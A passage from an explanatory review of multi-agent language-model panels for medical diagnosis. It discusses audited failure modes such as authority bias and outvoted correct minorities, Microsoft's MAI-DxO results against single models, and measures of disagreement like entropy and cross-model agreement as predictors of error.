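| A member passes over a factual conflict | 9.33% | 14 |
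| The panel drops a correct minority view | 5.11% | 14 |
| The panel trusts a claim because of its source | 28.76% | 13 |
| The panel ignores contradictory reasons | 5.48% | 17 |
| The panel reverses itself without new evidence | 18.53% | 16 |

The wrong-specialty rate covers only systems that choose specialties for each case, and the reversal rate covers only discussions with more than one round.

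The auditor rarely missed a failure that the experts saw, but it wrongly flagged about a fifth of the steps they considered sound (average specificity 0.81). That figure comes from a sample with equal numbers of flagged and unflagged steps, so it doesn't carry over directly to the full set. The experts confirmed 152 of 200 flags overall, or 76%, and this share is easier to apply.

### What the main rates mean

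Members repeated earlier views in 98.42% of cases, but a case counts if any of its several members did so even once. The rate among individual contributions was 86.89%, and correcting for the auditor's errors in the expert check would lower it to roughly 75%. Some of this repetition is harmless, because a member that has nothing to add to a correct answer still counts as a failure. On MedQA, most of the systems answered more than 90% of questions correctly with the stronger base models.

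Even so, three-quarters is a lot. A clinician shouldn't count a member's agreement as a second opinion if the member points to no new evidence. When the first reading is wrong, repetition can spread the mistake. In one run, a member correctly answered a question about a skull bone but mistook the label on the specimen for a surgical clamp. Later contributions built on the mistaken idea that there was an operation, and the panel ended up unanimous on the wrong answer. Someone who read only the last round would have found no dissent, although the discussion had begun with a correct answer.

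The auditor flagged missing specialist reasoning at least once in 42.73% of cases. In one, a model acting as an internist described a photographed tumour as "reddish" and "moist", as a layperson might, but didn't assess whether it had bled. This supports the earlier suspicion that giving a model a medical title adds little. The rate is less reliable, since the experts confirmed only 12 of the 20 flags. It also includes MAC and ReConcile, whose members are general medical experts with no assigned specialty. HealthcareAgent, which uses general doctors and safety reviewers, had the highest rate, at 91.44%.

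In 28.76% of cases, the model writing the summary or final answer showed authority bias, meaning that it accepted a claim because of who made it or how it was presented. One question described a baby who was well at birth but began vomiting and having seizures after starting solid food. The paediatrician, geneticist and neonatologist models all diagnosed galactosaemia, an inability to process a sugar in milk. The summarising model cited their agreement and didn't check the timing of the symptoms. A baby with galactosaemia usually falls ill soon after the first milk feeds, so illness that begins with solid food points instead to an intolerance of fructose, the sugar in fruit.

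If experts confirmed 13 of every 20 flags across the whole set, the true rate of authority bias would be nearer 19%. The flagged rate also varies widely. In first-round summaries of text questions, the auditor flagged 2.3% with GPT-5.2 as the base model and 29.2% with Qwen-3, a much smaller model. On image questions, the rates were 37.2% for GPT-5.2 and 81.0% for GLM-4.6V. Part of that difference probably comes from the auditor's instructions, which count it as bias when a model accepts a description of an image without showing that it has inspected the image itself, so a summary can be flagged just because it is brief.

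Zhu and colleagues also report that authority bias grows during discussion, appearing in 35.30% of first-round summaries and 68.75% of third-round ones. However, only panels that failed to agree reached a third round, so the later summaries come from a small group of difficult questions. Longer discussion may well make the bias worse, but a fair test would have to follow the same cases from round to round.

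### A correct minority, outvoted

Panels dropped a correct minority view in 5.11% of cases. Here the panel already had the right answer, and the last steps removed it.

In one logged case, MedAgents received a brain scan and had to say whether the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain, were enlarged. Enlargement can mean that fluid is building up and pressing on the brain. The system assigned GLM-4.6V the roles of radiologist, cardiologist and internist. The radiologist reported that the ventricles were enlarged and that something might be pushing on the surrounding tissue. The other two called the ventricles normal.

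The summarising model's output mentioned the disagreement and the relevance of imaging expertise, but gave "normal" as the answer because two of the three members supported it. The correct answer was "enlarged". All three experts who reviewed the log agreed that the panel had suppressed a correct minority view.

Trusting the radiologist because of its title would have produced the right answer here, but that would have been authority bias, and the radiologist was the same model as the cardiologist. The panel needed another look at the scan. A doctor who saw the two-to-one vote and the words "possible mass effect" would probably have taken one.

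The 5.11% is hard to interpret as a measure of how badly panels treat dissent, because its denominator includes cases with no correct minority, such as those in which every member was right or every member was wrong. Calculating how often a panel rejects a lone correct member's answer would require the number of cases that had such a member, which Zhu and colleagues don't report. The figure could mean that panels usually listen to dissenters or that dissent is rare.

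Experts also disagreed about these labels more than about most of the others. In the check of the auditor, kappa was 0.50 for suppressed minorities, 0.48 for authority bias and 0.41 for ignored contradictions, which researchers usually call moderate agreement. It was 0.72 for inventing or misreading a finding. The low values suggest that even trained readers struggle to tell from a log why a panel settled on its answer. Gemini 3 Flash was also a base model in a quarter of the runs, so it sometimes audited its own discussions, which is another reason for caution.

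I would therefore treat the rates as rough.

### The same answer for conflicting reasons

Agreement on an answer can also hide disagreement about the reasons for it. Wang and Yang (2026), in *The Consistency Illusion*, illustrate this with atropine, a drug for a dangerously slow heartbeat. Three models vote unanimously for it, but their explanations differ. The first is that atropine stimulates the heart's adrenaline receptors, the second that it blocks the receptors through which the vagus nerve slows the heart, and the third that it prevents the breakdown of that nerve's chemical messenger. Only the second is right, and the third effect would slow the heart further.

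To see how discussion affects this, Wang and Yang had three copies of Qwen 2.5 72B answer about 500 questions from MedQA and 500 from MedThink-Bench, a set of medical questions with reasoning written by experts. The copies then read each other's answers and responded again. For the copies that supported the winning answer, a program matched each step of one explanation to the closest step in another, flagged contradictions, and scored how similar the matched steps were in meaning.

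| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA: contradictory steps | 10.4% | 3.5% |
| MedQA: similarity | 0.801 | 0.787 |
| MedThink-Bench: contradictory steps | 14.4% | 5.4% |
| MedThink-Bench: similarity | 0.801 | 0.769 |

Contradictions became rarer, but the explanations became slightly less similar. Wang and Yang call this the consistency illusion, in which members seem to agree more while sharing less of their reasoning.

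The drop in contradictions may not be real. The analysis leaves out questions on which no two members gave the same answer, and these rose from 0.4% of MedQA questions before the discussion to 15.2% after it. When the researchers made worst-case assumptions about these questions, contradictions were more common after discussion than in a panel that only voted. Discussion also split some panels that had agreed, so it does not always bring members together.

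Lower similarity isn't necessarily bad, either. Wang and Yang examined the 50 correct MedQA answers whose explanations matched least after discussion. In 23, the members gave different but compatible reasons. The researchers class this as a severe failure, but a doctor might find it reassuring that a blood test and a scan separately point to the same diagnosis. Only 2 of the 50 involved contradictory facts. The 11 in which a member adopted the majority's answer without any reasoning are more worrying, because those votes add nothing.

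Comparing panels' explanations with experts' reasoning gives firmer evidence that discussion can lose information. On MedThink-Bench, explanations written after discussion covered a smaller share of the experts' points than those of a panel that only voted, by 8.6 percentage points. Accuracy was essentially unchanged.

### Attempts to keep dissent visible

*Silence is Not Consensus* (2025) proposes adding a "Catfish Agent" to the panel to challenge the other members when they settle on an answer without real debate. How freely it can intervene depends on how difficult the moderator considers the case, and how forcefully it words its objections depends on how far the group already agrees. These adjustments are meant to keep constant or aggressive objections from derailing the discussion or burying important evidence.

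The tests of CAMP included a simpler version, the devil's advocate in the table above, which challenges every proposed diagnosis. It scored 4.4 points higher than a single model with both Llama and Gemma, and was the best method with Gemma. With GPT-OSS-20B, its F1 was slightly lower than a single model's, and the share of patients for whom it selected exactly the right diagnoses fell from 60% to 47%. The effect seems to depend heavily on the base model.

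An appointed dissenter also makes disagreement less useful as a warning. If its instructions require it to object to every answer, its objections don't indicate whether an answer is wrong. Lu and colleagues partly avoid this by telling the devil's advocate to vote for any diagnosis it can't challenge with specific evidence from the notes. A system could also exclude the dissenter's vote but still show the clinician its argument.

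Wang and Yang changed the form of the discussion instead. Under their Grounded Debate Protocol, every member must state a specific claim and name the medical fact that supports it. During the discussion, each member must also agree with, disagree with or extend a particular claim by another member. A member may change its answer only if it finds a better-supported claim or an error in its own reasoning. The protocol needs no extra model calls and lengthens the output by about 9%.

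The protocol raised the similarity of explanations after discussion from 0.787 to 0.912 on MedQA, and the share of questions without a majority fell from 15.2% to 0.4%. It also left more contradictions visible, which gives a clinician something definite to check. Among the 50 least similar explanations for correct answers, the number containing contradictory facts rose from 2 to 12. But accuracy fell by 2.4 points with Qwen on both benchmarks and by 6 points in a 100-question test with Llama 3.3, although all these differences could be due to chance.

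A simpler measure is to have members answer before they see the others' opinions, and to keep those first answers. Most of the systems above already collect them. In Wang and Yang's experiment, stopping after the first answers would have lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points and preserved more of the experts' reasoning. Keeping the first answers also shows when a member later changes its answer.

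Zhu and colleagues go further and recommend giving clinicians a kind of minority report, with the distribution of votes, the dissenters' reasons, any changes between rounds and any unresolved contradictions. For the brain scan, the report would have needed only one line stating that the radiologist saw enlarged ventricles and the other two did not. The researchers haven't tested whether such reports help clinicians. The reports would also include many minority views that are wrong, and doctors would have to spend time dismissing each one.

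## Whether a panel is more accurate than one strong model

Discussion can erase a correct minority view, but a hospital might accept this if panels made fewer mistakes overall. As evidence that panels do, developers usually show that a panel outscored one model on the same cases. Teamwork may explain such a result, but the panel may also have included a better model than the single one, used far more computation, or had better instructions.

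### What a fair comparison holds equal

Researchers should test whether a panel of language models, like a group of doctors, beats its best member and not just its average one. They should choose that member using separate cases from those used to test the panel. If five equally good models answer the same 100 questions, one will score highest by luck, and comparing the panel with that score would make the panel look worse than it is.

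Many panels consist of one base model in several roles, so their best member is the base model itself. A fair comparison gives that model, working alone, as much computation as the panel used. It could use this to reason for longer, or to answer the question several times and take a vote. The answers can differ because models choose their words partly at random. This voting method, called self-consistency, needs no roles, moderator or discussion.

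How much a vote helps depends on how the model's mistakes are spread over the cases. Suppose a model is right 65% of the time when asked once, and a case counts as solved if at least three of five separate answers are right. If the model has a 65% chance on every case, voting raises its accuracy to 76%. If it instead has a 90% chance on half the cases and a 40% chance on the other half, voting raises accuracy on the easy half to 99% but lowers it on the hard half to 32%, so overall accuracy stays at 65%. In real diagnosis, the wrong answers may be spread over many diseases, and the right one can then win with only two votes. Even so, the accuracy of repeated answers can't be worked out from a model's single-answer score and has to be tested.

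Exam questions give a panel and a single model the same facts about the patient. When each chooses its own questions and tests, they may end up with different facts, and the one that orders the decisive scan has an advantage that has little to do with combining opinions. This matters when evaluating Microsoft's MAI-DxO, the best-known medical panel.

### How MAI-DxO works through a case

Microsoft first described the system in a preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built a test from 304 case records that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. For each case, they first gave the model only two or three sentences about the patient. The model could then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis, but it could commit only once.

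Another language model, the "gatekeeper", held the full record and answered these requests. It refused vague requests, such as "blood work", but gave results for specific tests, such as a blood count. It also withheld interpretations. If a model ordered a test that the real doctors had never done, the gatekeeper made up a plausible result that fitted the rest of the case. In early trials it had replied "not available", from which the model could infer that it was pursuing the wrong line of investigation.

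The gatekeeper had access to the final diagnosis, so a result it invented might have contained a clue. Nori and colleagues had physicians review 508 of its responses. They flagged eight as possible problems and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis.

MAI-DxO handles such a case with five roles, all played by one base model. The roles are jobs within a diagnosis and don't correspond to medical specialties:

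- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best separate them.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could disprove it.
- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests where they would be as informative, and vetoes expensive ones that would reveal little.
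- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

For the patient with breathlessness and chest pain, Dr. Hypothesis might list embolism, pneumonia and heart failure. Dr. Test-Chooser might propose a scan of the lung arteries, and Dr. Stewardship might suggest starting with a cheap blood test that can help rule out a clot. The roles debate and agree on one action, and the gatekeeper's reply starts the next round. The panel commits to a diagnosis once its certainty passes a threshold.

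The roles do different parts of one job, so they don't produce five separate diagnoses, and a clinician couldn't use a split vote as a warning.

Every visit and test adds to a bill. A visit costs $300 and covers all questions asked before the next order for tests. A program matched each test to a standard US billing code and took the price from a large health system's 2023 list. The dollar figures are therefore estimates of what the investigation would cost in an American hospital. Running the models cost only about 15 cents per case.

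OpenAI's o3 graded each final diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the published one, using a scale that physicians had written. A score of 4 or 5, which meant that treatment would be largely the same, counted as correct. Physicians independently graded 112 diagnoses, half from the panel and half from doctors. They disagreed with o3's verdict on five, and thought it was too strict in four of those.

### The 2025 results

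Nori and colleagues ran several versions of the panel with o3 as the base model. All of these results come from simulated encounters.

| System | Correct | Tests and visits, per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Panel with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Panel without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several panels, combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Without a budget, the panel solved about ten more of the 304 cases than o3 alone, but the difference could have been due to chance, according to the researchers' statistical test. The saving on diagnostic tests was much clearer, since the panel with a budget was about as accurate as o3 and spent less than a third as much.

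To reach 85.5%, the researchers ran several panels independently on each case and had another panel choose the best diagnosis. This added 3.6 points to the single panel's score, slightly more than the 3.3 points that the roles had added to o3's. Repetition therefore improved accuracy at least as much as the roles did. The study lacks an obvious comparison, in which o3 works through each case several times without roles and a final call picks among its answers. This would not have been expensive at 15 cents per case.

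The combined panels also had more information about the patient, because each panel ran its own investigation. Their total test cost, which includes every test any panel ordered with duplicates counted once, was still slightly lower than o3's. For roughly the same spending on tests, the combined panels solved about 21 more cases, a difference too large to attribute to chance. This is good evidence that the whole arrangement works better than o3 with a short prompt, but it doesn't show which part is responsible.

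The short prompt is a weakness in all these comparisons. It contained instructions to order tests and ask questions, to format them in a set way, and to gather enough information for a diagnosis. Unlike the panel's instructions, it didn't cover ranking the possibilities, looking for contrary evidence or saving money. Nori and colleagues suspect that models given a simple prompt fall back on behavior from their general-purpose training, which the panel's structure may override. If so, a single model with a longer prompt might make many of the same gains.

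In one of their examples, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Working alone, o3 focused on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. In the panel's first round, Dr. Hypothesis raised the possibility of a poison inside the hospital. The panel asked about hand sanitizer, the patient admitted drinking it, and a blood test confirmed the diagnosis, at a cost of $795. The panel did better because it asked a better question, which a single model could also have asked.

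The panel helped most other models more than it helped o3. It raised accuracy by an average of 11 points across models from several companies, and weaker models generally gained the most. Only o3 and its smaller relative o4-mini had gains too small to rule out chance.

### The *Science* results

Microsoft published a larger study in *Science* in October 2026. The study kept the 304 hard cases and added 325 encounters from a database of emergency department records, all involving patients the hospital then admitted. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that MAI-DxO got 83.2% of the hard cases and 80.3% of the emergency cases right, while generalist physicians got 36.1% and 46.8%.

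The physicians did better than those in the 2025 study, who had averaged 19.9% on 56 of the hard cases. They could consult reference materials, whereas Microsoft had barred the 2025 group from searching online because they might have found the published answers. Like the earlier group, they worked alone on cases that would normally go to specialists or a team.

These comparisons with physicians are little help in judging the value of a panel. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model, scored 78.9% on the hard cases with a short prompt and no panel. GPT-5 alone therefore accounts for about nine-tenths of the Microsoft system's lead over the physicians.

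The panel's own contribution is the difference between a base model's score alone and its score inside MAI-DxO. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, a Ukrainian version of a report by the technology news site TechCrunch, gives scores for two more models on the hard cases:

| Base model | Alone | In the panel | Gain | Share of errors removed |
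|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | almost 69% | about 22 points | about 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | almost 87% | about 15 points | about half |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | 83.2% | 4.3 points | about 20% |

For GPT-5, a gain of 4.3 points means the panel solved a net 13 more cases out of 304. The strength of that evidence depends on how many cases changed in each direction. If the panel solved 13 cases that GPT-5 had missed and lost none, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. If it solved 33 and lost 20, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten.

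Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small and fast Google model, gained far more, but its panel still scored about ten points lower than GPT-5 alone. A hospital that could afford either would do better to buy the stronger model than to build a panel from the weaker one.

The most surprising result is GPT-5.5's score on the hard cases. OpenAI released the model in April 2026 as a successor to GPT-5, yet it scored about seven points lower than GPT-5 when each worked alone. It did well on the emergency cases, scoring about 85%. It seems unlikely that the newer model knew less medicine. It may have stopped investigating too soon, or the short prompt may have suited it badly. Either way, part of the panel's 15-point gain probably reflects a poor baseline. The GPT-5.5 panel leads the best single model in the table by only about eight points.

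Eight points is still a substantial lead, about 24 more patients with the right diagnosis. But it combines the effects of a newer model, better instructions and more computation, and the published scores don't show how much each contributed. A clean test would give GPT-5.5 all five roles' instructions in one prompt and as much computation as the panel, and have it work through each case several times.

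On the emergency cases, adding a panel barely changed accuracy or cost for either GPT-5 or GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without the panel. The headline score of 80.3% appears to belong to the GPT-5 panel. That is nearly five points below GPT-5.5 alone, so for these patients changing the model helped more than adding a panel.

### Microsoft's explanation

According to Сизов, Microsoft's researchers responded that accuracy gains naturally shrink as models approach a theoretical maximum. A company spokesperson added that the system also addresses the wider problem of combining good accuracy with low cost.

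The first point must be true to some extent, because a model that is right 95% of the time can't gain 20 percentage points. Some case records may also lack the evidence needed to settle the diagnosis, which would put the maximum accuracy below 100%.

But the maximum doesn't explain GPT-5's emergency results. Its panel scored about 80% on cases where GPT-5.5 alone scored about 85%, so a score at least five points higher was possible. The GPT-5.5 panel also did better than the GPT-5 panel on the hard cases, so the GPT-5 panel's 83.2% was not the maximum there either. GPT-5 may have reached its own limit, because no arrangement of roles could supply medical knowledge it lacked. That would be a reason to use a better base model or add a different one.

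The argument about cost is stronger, at least for hard cases. The panel cut GPT-5's estimated cost per case from about $8,400 to about $5,400 while slightly improving its accuracy. These sums are the prices of tests and visits under the method that Nori and colleagues set out, although Sizov describes them as the cost of running the AI. Such a saving can matter to patients for more than the money, since fewer tests may mean fewer biopsies and less waiting. But the estimates don't include pain, risk or delay, and no hospital has yet shown that it saved the money.

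IBTimes UK also repeats Microsoft's figure that the panel's tests cost between a third and a half as much as those the physicians chose. That ratio may not apply to the panel's most accurate setting. In 2025, the physicians spent $2,963 per case, and the panel without a budget spent $4,735. The panel spent less than the physicians only when the researchers gave it a budget, which lowered its accuracy by about two points.

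### Tests with other panels

Results for designs other than MAI-DxO are mixed. MedAgentBoard, a 2025 benchmark, compared panels with single models and with conventional methods, meaning software trained for one particular task. Panels did not consistently beat an advanced single model on written medical questions. Conventional methods generally did best on questions about medical images and on predictions from patients' electronic records. Panels were most useful for automating multi-step clinical workflows, where they completed more of the steps.

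That pattern makes sense because a long task gives members separate work to do and more chances to notice that something is missing. An exam question has little work to divide, so the members mostly repeat one another, as Zhu and colleagues saw in their audit. MAI-DxO's stepwise investigations look more like the long task.

Few medical studies give the panel and the single model equal computation. MedCon-1, for example, made six model calls for each one its baseline made. The CAMP experiments come closer because Lu and colleagues included a plain vote among copies of the same model. With Llama as the base model, that vote nearly matched CAMP, but with two other models it did worse than a single answer. The strength of repeated sampling as a baseline therefore depends on the base model.

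Wang and Yang's experiment separates the effect of discussion from that of voting more cleanly, because the same three model copies answered before and after discussion. The extra computation barely improved accuracy.

None of this evidence comes from patients under care. Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston plan a study in which consenting patients will talk to MAI-DxO in addition to receiving their usual care. The researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors', which should show how the system performs with real conversations and incomplete information. To learn whether the panel is more accurate than a single model, they would also need to test its base model alone on the same cases.

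### Where a panel is likely to help

The case for a panel is strongest when the base model performs poorly on the task alone. This is true of small models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it can also be true of a strong model that investigates badly with a short prompt, as GPT-5.5 seems to have done. A hospital with a weak model should first check whether it can use a better one, since privacy rules, for example, may require it to run models on its own computers. If the model is already strong, the hospital should try better instructions first.

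Panels also have an advantage on hard cases, but it depends on why the cases are hard. GPT-5 made mistakes on roughly one in five of both the emergency cases and the journal's cases, but the panel reduced mistakes only on the journal's cases. The journal chooses cases because they are puzzling and instructive, and the first plausible diagnosis is often wrong, so a role that keeps looking for contrary evidence has more to find. An emergency diagnosis may be wrong for reasons that more debate would not fix, such as a sparse record or two conditions that look alike on the day.

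The same habit could do harm in ordinary practice. Nori and colleagues point out that none of their 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so they couldn't measure false alarms. The emergency cases can't be used to measure them either, because every patient was ill enough for the hospital to admit. Nobody knows how often a panel built to look for rare diseases would wrongly diagnose one in a patient with a minor complaint, such as a pulled muscle.

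Panels can also gain more when their members know different things, as Barabucci and colleagues' pooled lists suggested. Microsoft's results can't show how much this variety would add to MAI-DxO. The company tried models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, but the design Nori and colleagues describe uses the same model for all five roles, so roles such as Dr. Hypothesis and Dr. Challenger have the same gaps in knowledge.

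## How disagreement is measured and how well it predicts error

A panel that is no more accurate than its base model can still be useful if its members disagree mainly on the cases it gets wrong. Researchers test this with several measures of disagreement, and the choice of measure affects which cases look doubtful.

### From a vote count to a measure of disagreement

The simplest measure is vote share, the fraction of specialists that rank the winning diagnosis first. For the patient with breathlessness and chest pain, two of the three specialists ranked pulmonary embolism first, so the vote share is 2/3. Like the vote itself, this measure doesn't account for each specialist's confidence in its diagnosis.

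Entropy takes all the probabilities into account:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the possible diagnoses and ln is the natural logarithm, so entropy is measured in nats. Entropy is zero when one diagnosis has all the probability. With three diagnoses, its maximum is ln 3, about 1.10, when all three are equally likely.

| | Embolism | Pneumonia | Heart failure | Entropy |
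|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Specialist B | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Specialist C | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.64 |
| Average of the three | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 1.02 |

The averaged answer has an entropy of 1.02, close to the maximum, so the panel as a whole is very unsure. Much of that uncertainty is already present in the specialists' separate answers, whose entropies average 0.78. The remaining 0.24 comes from disagreement between the specialists and is called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It equals the average distance of their answers from the panel's average, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so a designer can calculate how much each specialist contributes. Specialist C accounts for 57% of it.

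Two panels with the same average can disagree by very different amounts. For example, three other specialists might all give embolism 0.47, pneumonia 0.37 and heart failure 0.16, with no disagreement.

| | Original panel | Three identical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for embolism | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Entropy of the average | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Mean entropy of the members | 0.78 | 1.02 |
| Disagreement | 0.24 | 0 |

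In the original panel, someone should find out why C favours pneumonia so strongly, because at least one specialist may have misread or missed something. If all three give the same uncertain answer, comparing their reasons would probably reveal little, and the patient may just need a scan. A warning based on votes or on disagreement alone would not flag that second case, although every specialist gave embolism less than an even chance. The entropy of the average flags both cases but doesn't distinguish them, so a designer has good reason to record the disagreement as well.

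In many panels, each member gives only a diagnosis, without probabilities. Each member's entropy then counts as zero, so all 0.64 nats of entropy from a two-to-one split count as disagreement. Better estimates can come from asking each model the same question several times and using the share of its answers that name embolism as its probability.

### Grouping answers that mean the same thing

These formulas work on free text only after a program has grouped the answers that mean the same thing. Suppose that ten answers about another patient include "heart attack" four times, "myocardial infarction" three times, "MI" twice and "pericarditis", an inflammation of the sac around the heart, once. Counted as four different answers, they have an entropy of 1.28 nats. The first three are names for one condition, so the answers actually split nine to one, and the entropy is 0.33 nats.

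Semantic clustering groups answers by meaning before counting them. In the usual method, a language model compares two answers and puts them in the same group if each implies the other. Researchers call the entropy of the resulting groups semantic entropy.

Medical terms are hard to match because they come at different levels of detail. "Inferior myocardial infarction", which affects the lower wall of the heart, implies "heart attack", but the reverse isn't true. A strict program would separate the two terms and report a disagreement that few doctors would recognise, wasting a clinician's time. A loose one might treat a stroke caused by a clot and a stroke caused by bleeding as the same diagnosis. This can hide a disagreement that should have prompted a check, since a drug that dissolves clots can kill a patient who is bleeding.

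Textual similarity scores don't require sorting answers into separate groups, but they can be high even when two answers are opposites. In *Fusion-Augmented Large Language Models*, Siam, Hossain Faruk and colleagues (2025) asked two models to answer 1 if a chest X-ray showed disease and 0 if it didn't, then compared the answers using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. In a test with 50 cases, the models gave different answers on four, and those four scored about 0.915. The researchers counted them as disagreements because their cutoff was 0.95. With a cutoff of 0.90, they would have counted them as agreements.

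### Asking one model again, or asking a different one

The simplest way to look for disagreement is to ask one model the same question repeatedly. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) did this with ten open models and 1,810 exam-style questions from eleven clinical specialties. It had each model answer every question ten times and computed the entropy of the options the model chose. This entropy separated right answers from wrong ones better than the model's stated confidence or the probabilities of the words in its answer.

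The signal was weaker on the kinds of question that were harder for models, such as those about procedures and operations. Its strength also had little to do with a model's accuracy on medical questions. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest of the ten, answered only about 51% of the obstetrics and gynaecology questions correctly, yet its entropy was the best predictor of errors in that specialty. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, answered about 89% of the paediatrics questions correctly, but a slightly less accurate model had confidence that more closely matched its accuracy in that specialty.

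Repeated sampling can't detect a mistake that a model makes every time. If it answers "embolism" ten times out of ten, the entropy is zero, whether or not the patient has one. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, address this by comparing a model's answers with those of other models as well as with each other. They compute three numbers:

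Within-model uncertainty = 1 − the average similarity among the model's own answers

Total uncertainty = 1 − the average similarity between its answers and other models' answers

Between-model uncertainty = total − within-model

Suppose the first and second models always answer "embolism" and the third always answers "pneumonia". If matching answers have a similarity of 1 and different answers have a similarity of 0, the first model's within-model uncertainty is 0 and its total uncertainty is 0.5. The 0.5 comes entirely from the third model's different answer, which asking the first model again would not reveal.

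The researchers tested these measures with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer, on ten tasks that included factual questions, arithmetic, translation and summaries. To keep computation equal, they compared ten answers from one model with two answers from each of the five. Total uncertainty ranked right and wrong answers better than within-model uncertainty did. Comparing models helped most when a model's own answers hardly varied, where repeated sampling fails, and when a question had a single correct answer, as many diagnostic questions do. However, none of the ten tasks was medical.

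A second model can provide a warning without writing its own answer. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had one model answer a question and another read the answer. They measured how improbable each successive token (a word or piece of a word) was under the second model, and combined these measurements into a number called perplexity. For a one-token answer, perplexity is 1 divided by the token's probability. If the panel's answer were the single token "embolism", the perplexity would be 1.4 for specialist B, which gave that token a probability of 0.70, and 8.3 for specialist C, which gave it 0.12.

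On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, the second model's perplexity predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. The size of the gap in ability between the two models had no clear effect on the MMLU results, so the second model didn't have to be the stronger one. That would suit a hospital that can afford only one large model. But all the models tested were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and on some general-knowledge questions the first model's own probabilities predicted errors better. The method also needs access to token probabilities, which some companies don't provide.

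The main attraction of this signal is that it takes little computation. Gorbett and Jana acknowledge that semantic entropy predicts errors better, but takes 10 to 100 times as much computation per question because it needs repeated answers from one model. Hamidieh and colleagues compared different models with repeated samples of one, using equal computation. Their results favour different models, although neither approach can detect mistakes that all the models share.

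### Two tests of agreement as a sign of accuracy

Siam and colleagues ran one of the few medical tests of agreement between models from different makers. They gave GPT-4 and a Claude model, both from around 2024, 234 studies from CheXpert, a public collection of real chest X-rays with labels for 14 findings. With only the images, the models agreed on 170 cases (72.6%), and 77.6% of the agreed answers were right. In a smaller test of 50 cases that came with written clinical notes, the models agreed on 46 (92%), and the study reports that 91.3% of those answers were right.

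In the image-only test, Claude, the better model, was almost as accurate when GPT-4 gave a different answer as when the two agreed. Claude was right on 132 of the 170 cases where they agreed (78%) and 48 of the 64 where they differed (75%). For Claude, these counts don't support the researchers' conclusion that agreement is a strong sign of a trustworthy answer.

| | Right when the models agreed | Right when they differed | AUROC of agreement |
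|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 77.6% | 75% | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 | 77.6% | 23% | 0.73 |

Disagreement helped identify GPT-4's errors but was almost no help in identifying Claude's. This can happen whenever one model is much stronger, because most disagreements then come from the weaker model's mistakes. A hospital that relied on Claude's answers and reviewed every disagreement would have reviewed 27% of its cases, and Claude's error rate in those cases would have been about the same as in the rest. Accuracy was also poor compared with always answering "no", which would have been right for the 196 of 234 cases (84%) that the study's tables class as negative.

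The 91.3% figure is even less useful, because the researchers generated the clinical notes from the answer labels. Each note stated which findings were present and which were absent, so the models could agree by reading the answer in the note. The figures also contradict each other. Both models supposedly got the same 42 cases right, but Claude got only 38 right in total. And 39 of the 50 cases count as positive, although the 234 cases they came from contain only 38 positives.

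Much better data come from an easier task. In *Beyond human gold standards*, Courvoisier, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues (2025) used eight small open models to determine from the abstracts of 1,020 rheumatology trials whether each trial tested a drug and how many patients it enrolled. They tried every combination of three to seven models and accepted an answer only if enough models in the combination gave it. The table shows the median results for the drug question.

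| Models that had to agree | Abstracts decided | Decisions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 99.8% | 92.9% |
| 3 of 4 | 91.8% | 96.2% |
| 4 of 5 | 86.6% | 97.8% |
| 3 of 3 | 76.1% | 98.2% |

Stricter rules raised accuracy towards 100% but left more abstracts for people to read. The results of the two rules for panels of three imply that the majority answer was wrong in about 24% of two-to-one splits, compared with under 2% of unanimous votes. Sending split votes to a clinician would therefore have focused their time on the answers more likely to be wrong.

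Weak models reduced accuracy only a little, because panels that included them reached agreement less often. When all five models had to agree, the best groups decided about 70% of the abstracts and the worst decided little more than 40%. In a hospital that required all the models to agree, a weak model would mean extra work for doctors.

Models that agreed could still be wrong. In 88 abstracts, at least four models agreed on an answer that contradicted the human reviewers. Another reviewer, who could read the models' explanations, sided with the models in 38 of these and with the humans in 50. Nobody rechecked abstracts where the models and the humans agreed, so the study would have missed any mistakes they shared. An abstract also usually states whether a trial tested a drug, whereas a patient's notes rarely state the diagnosis. The strong results show how well disagreement can predict error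 when the text contains the answer and the models tend to make different mistakes.

### Asking a model how sure it is

A panel is needed as a warning system only if a single model cannot recognise when it lacks the information to answer. Two 2026 studies altered medical exam questions so that models should have abstained, and in both, the models usually answered anyway.

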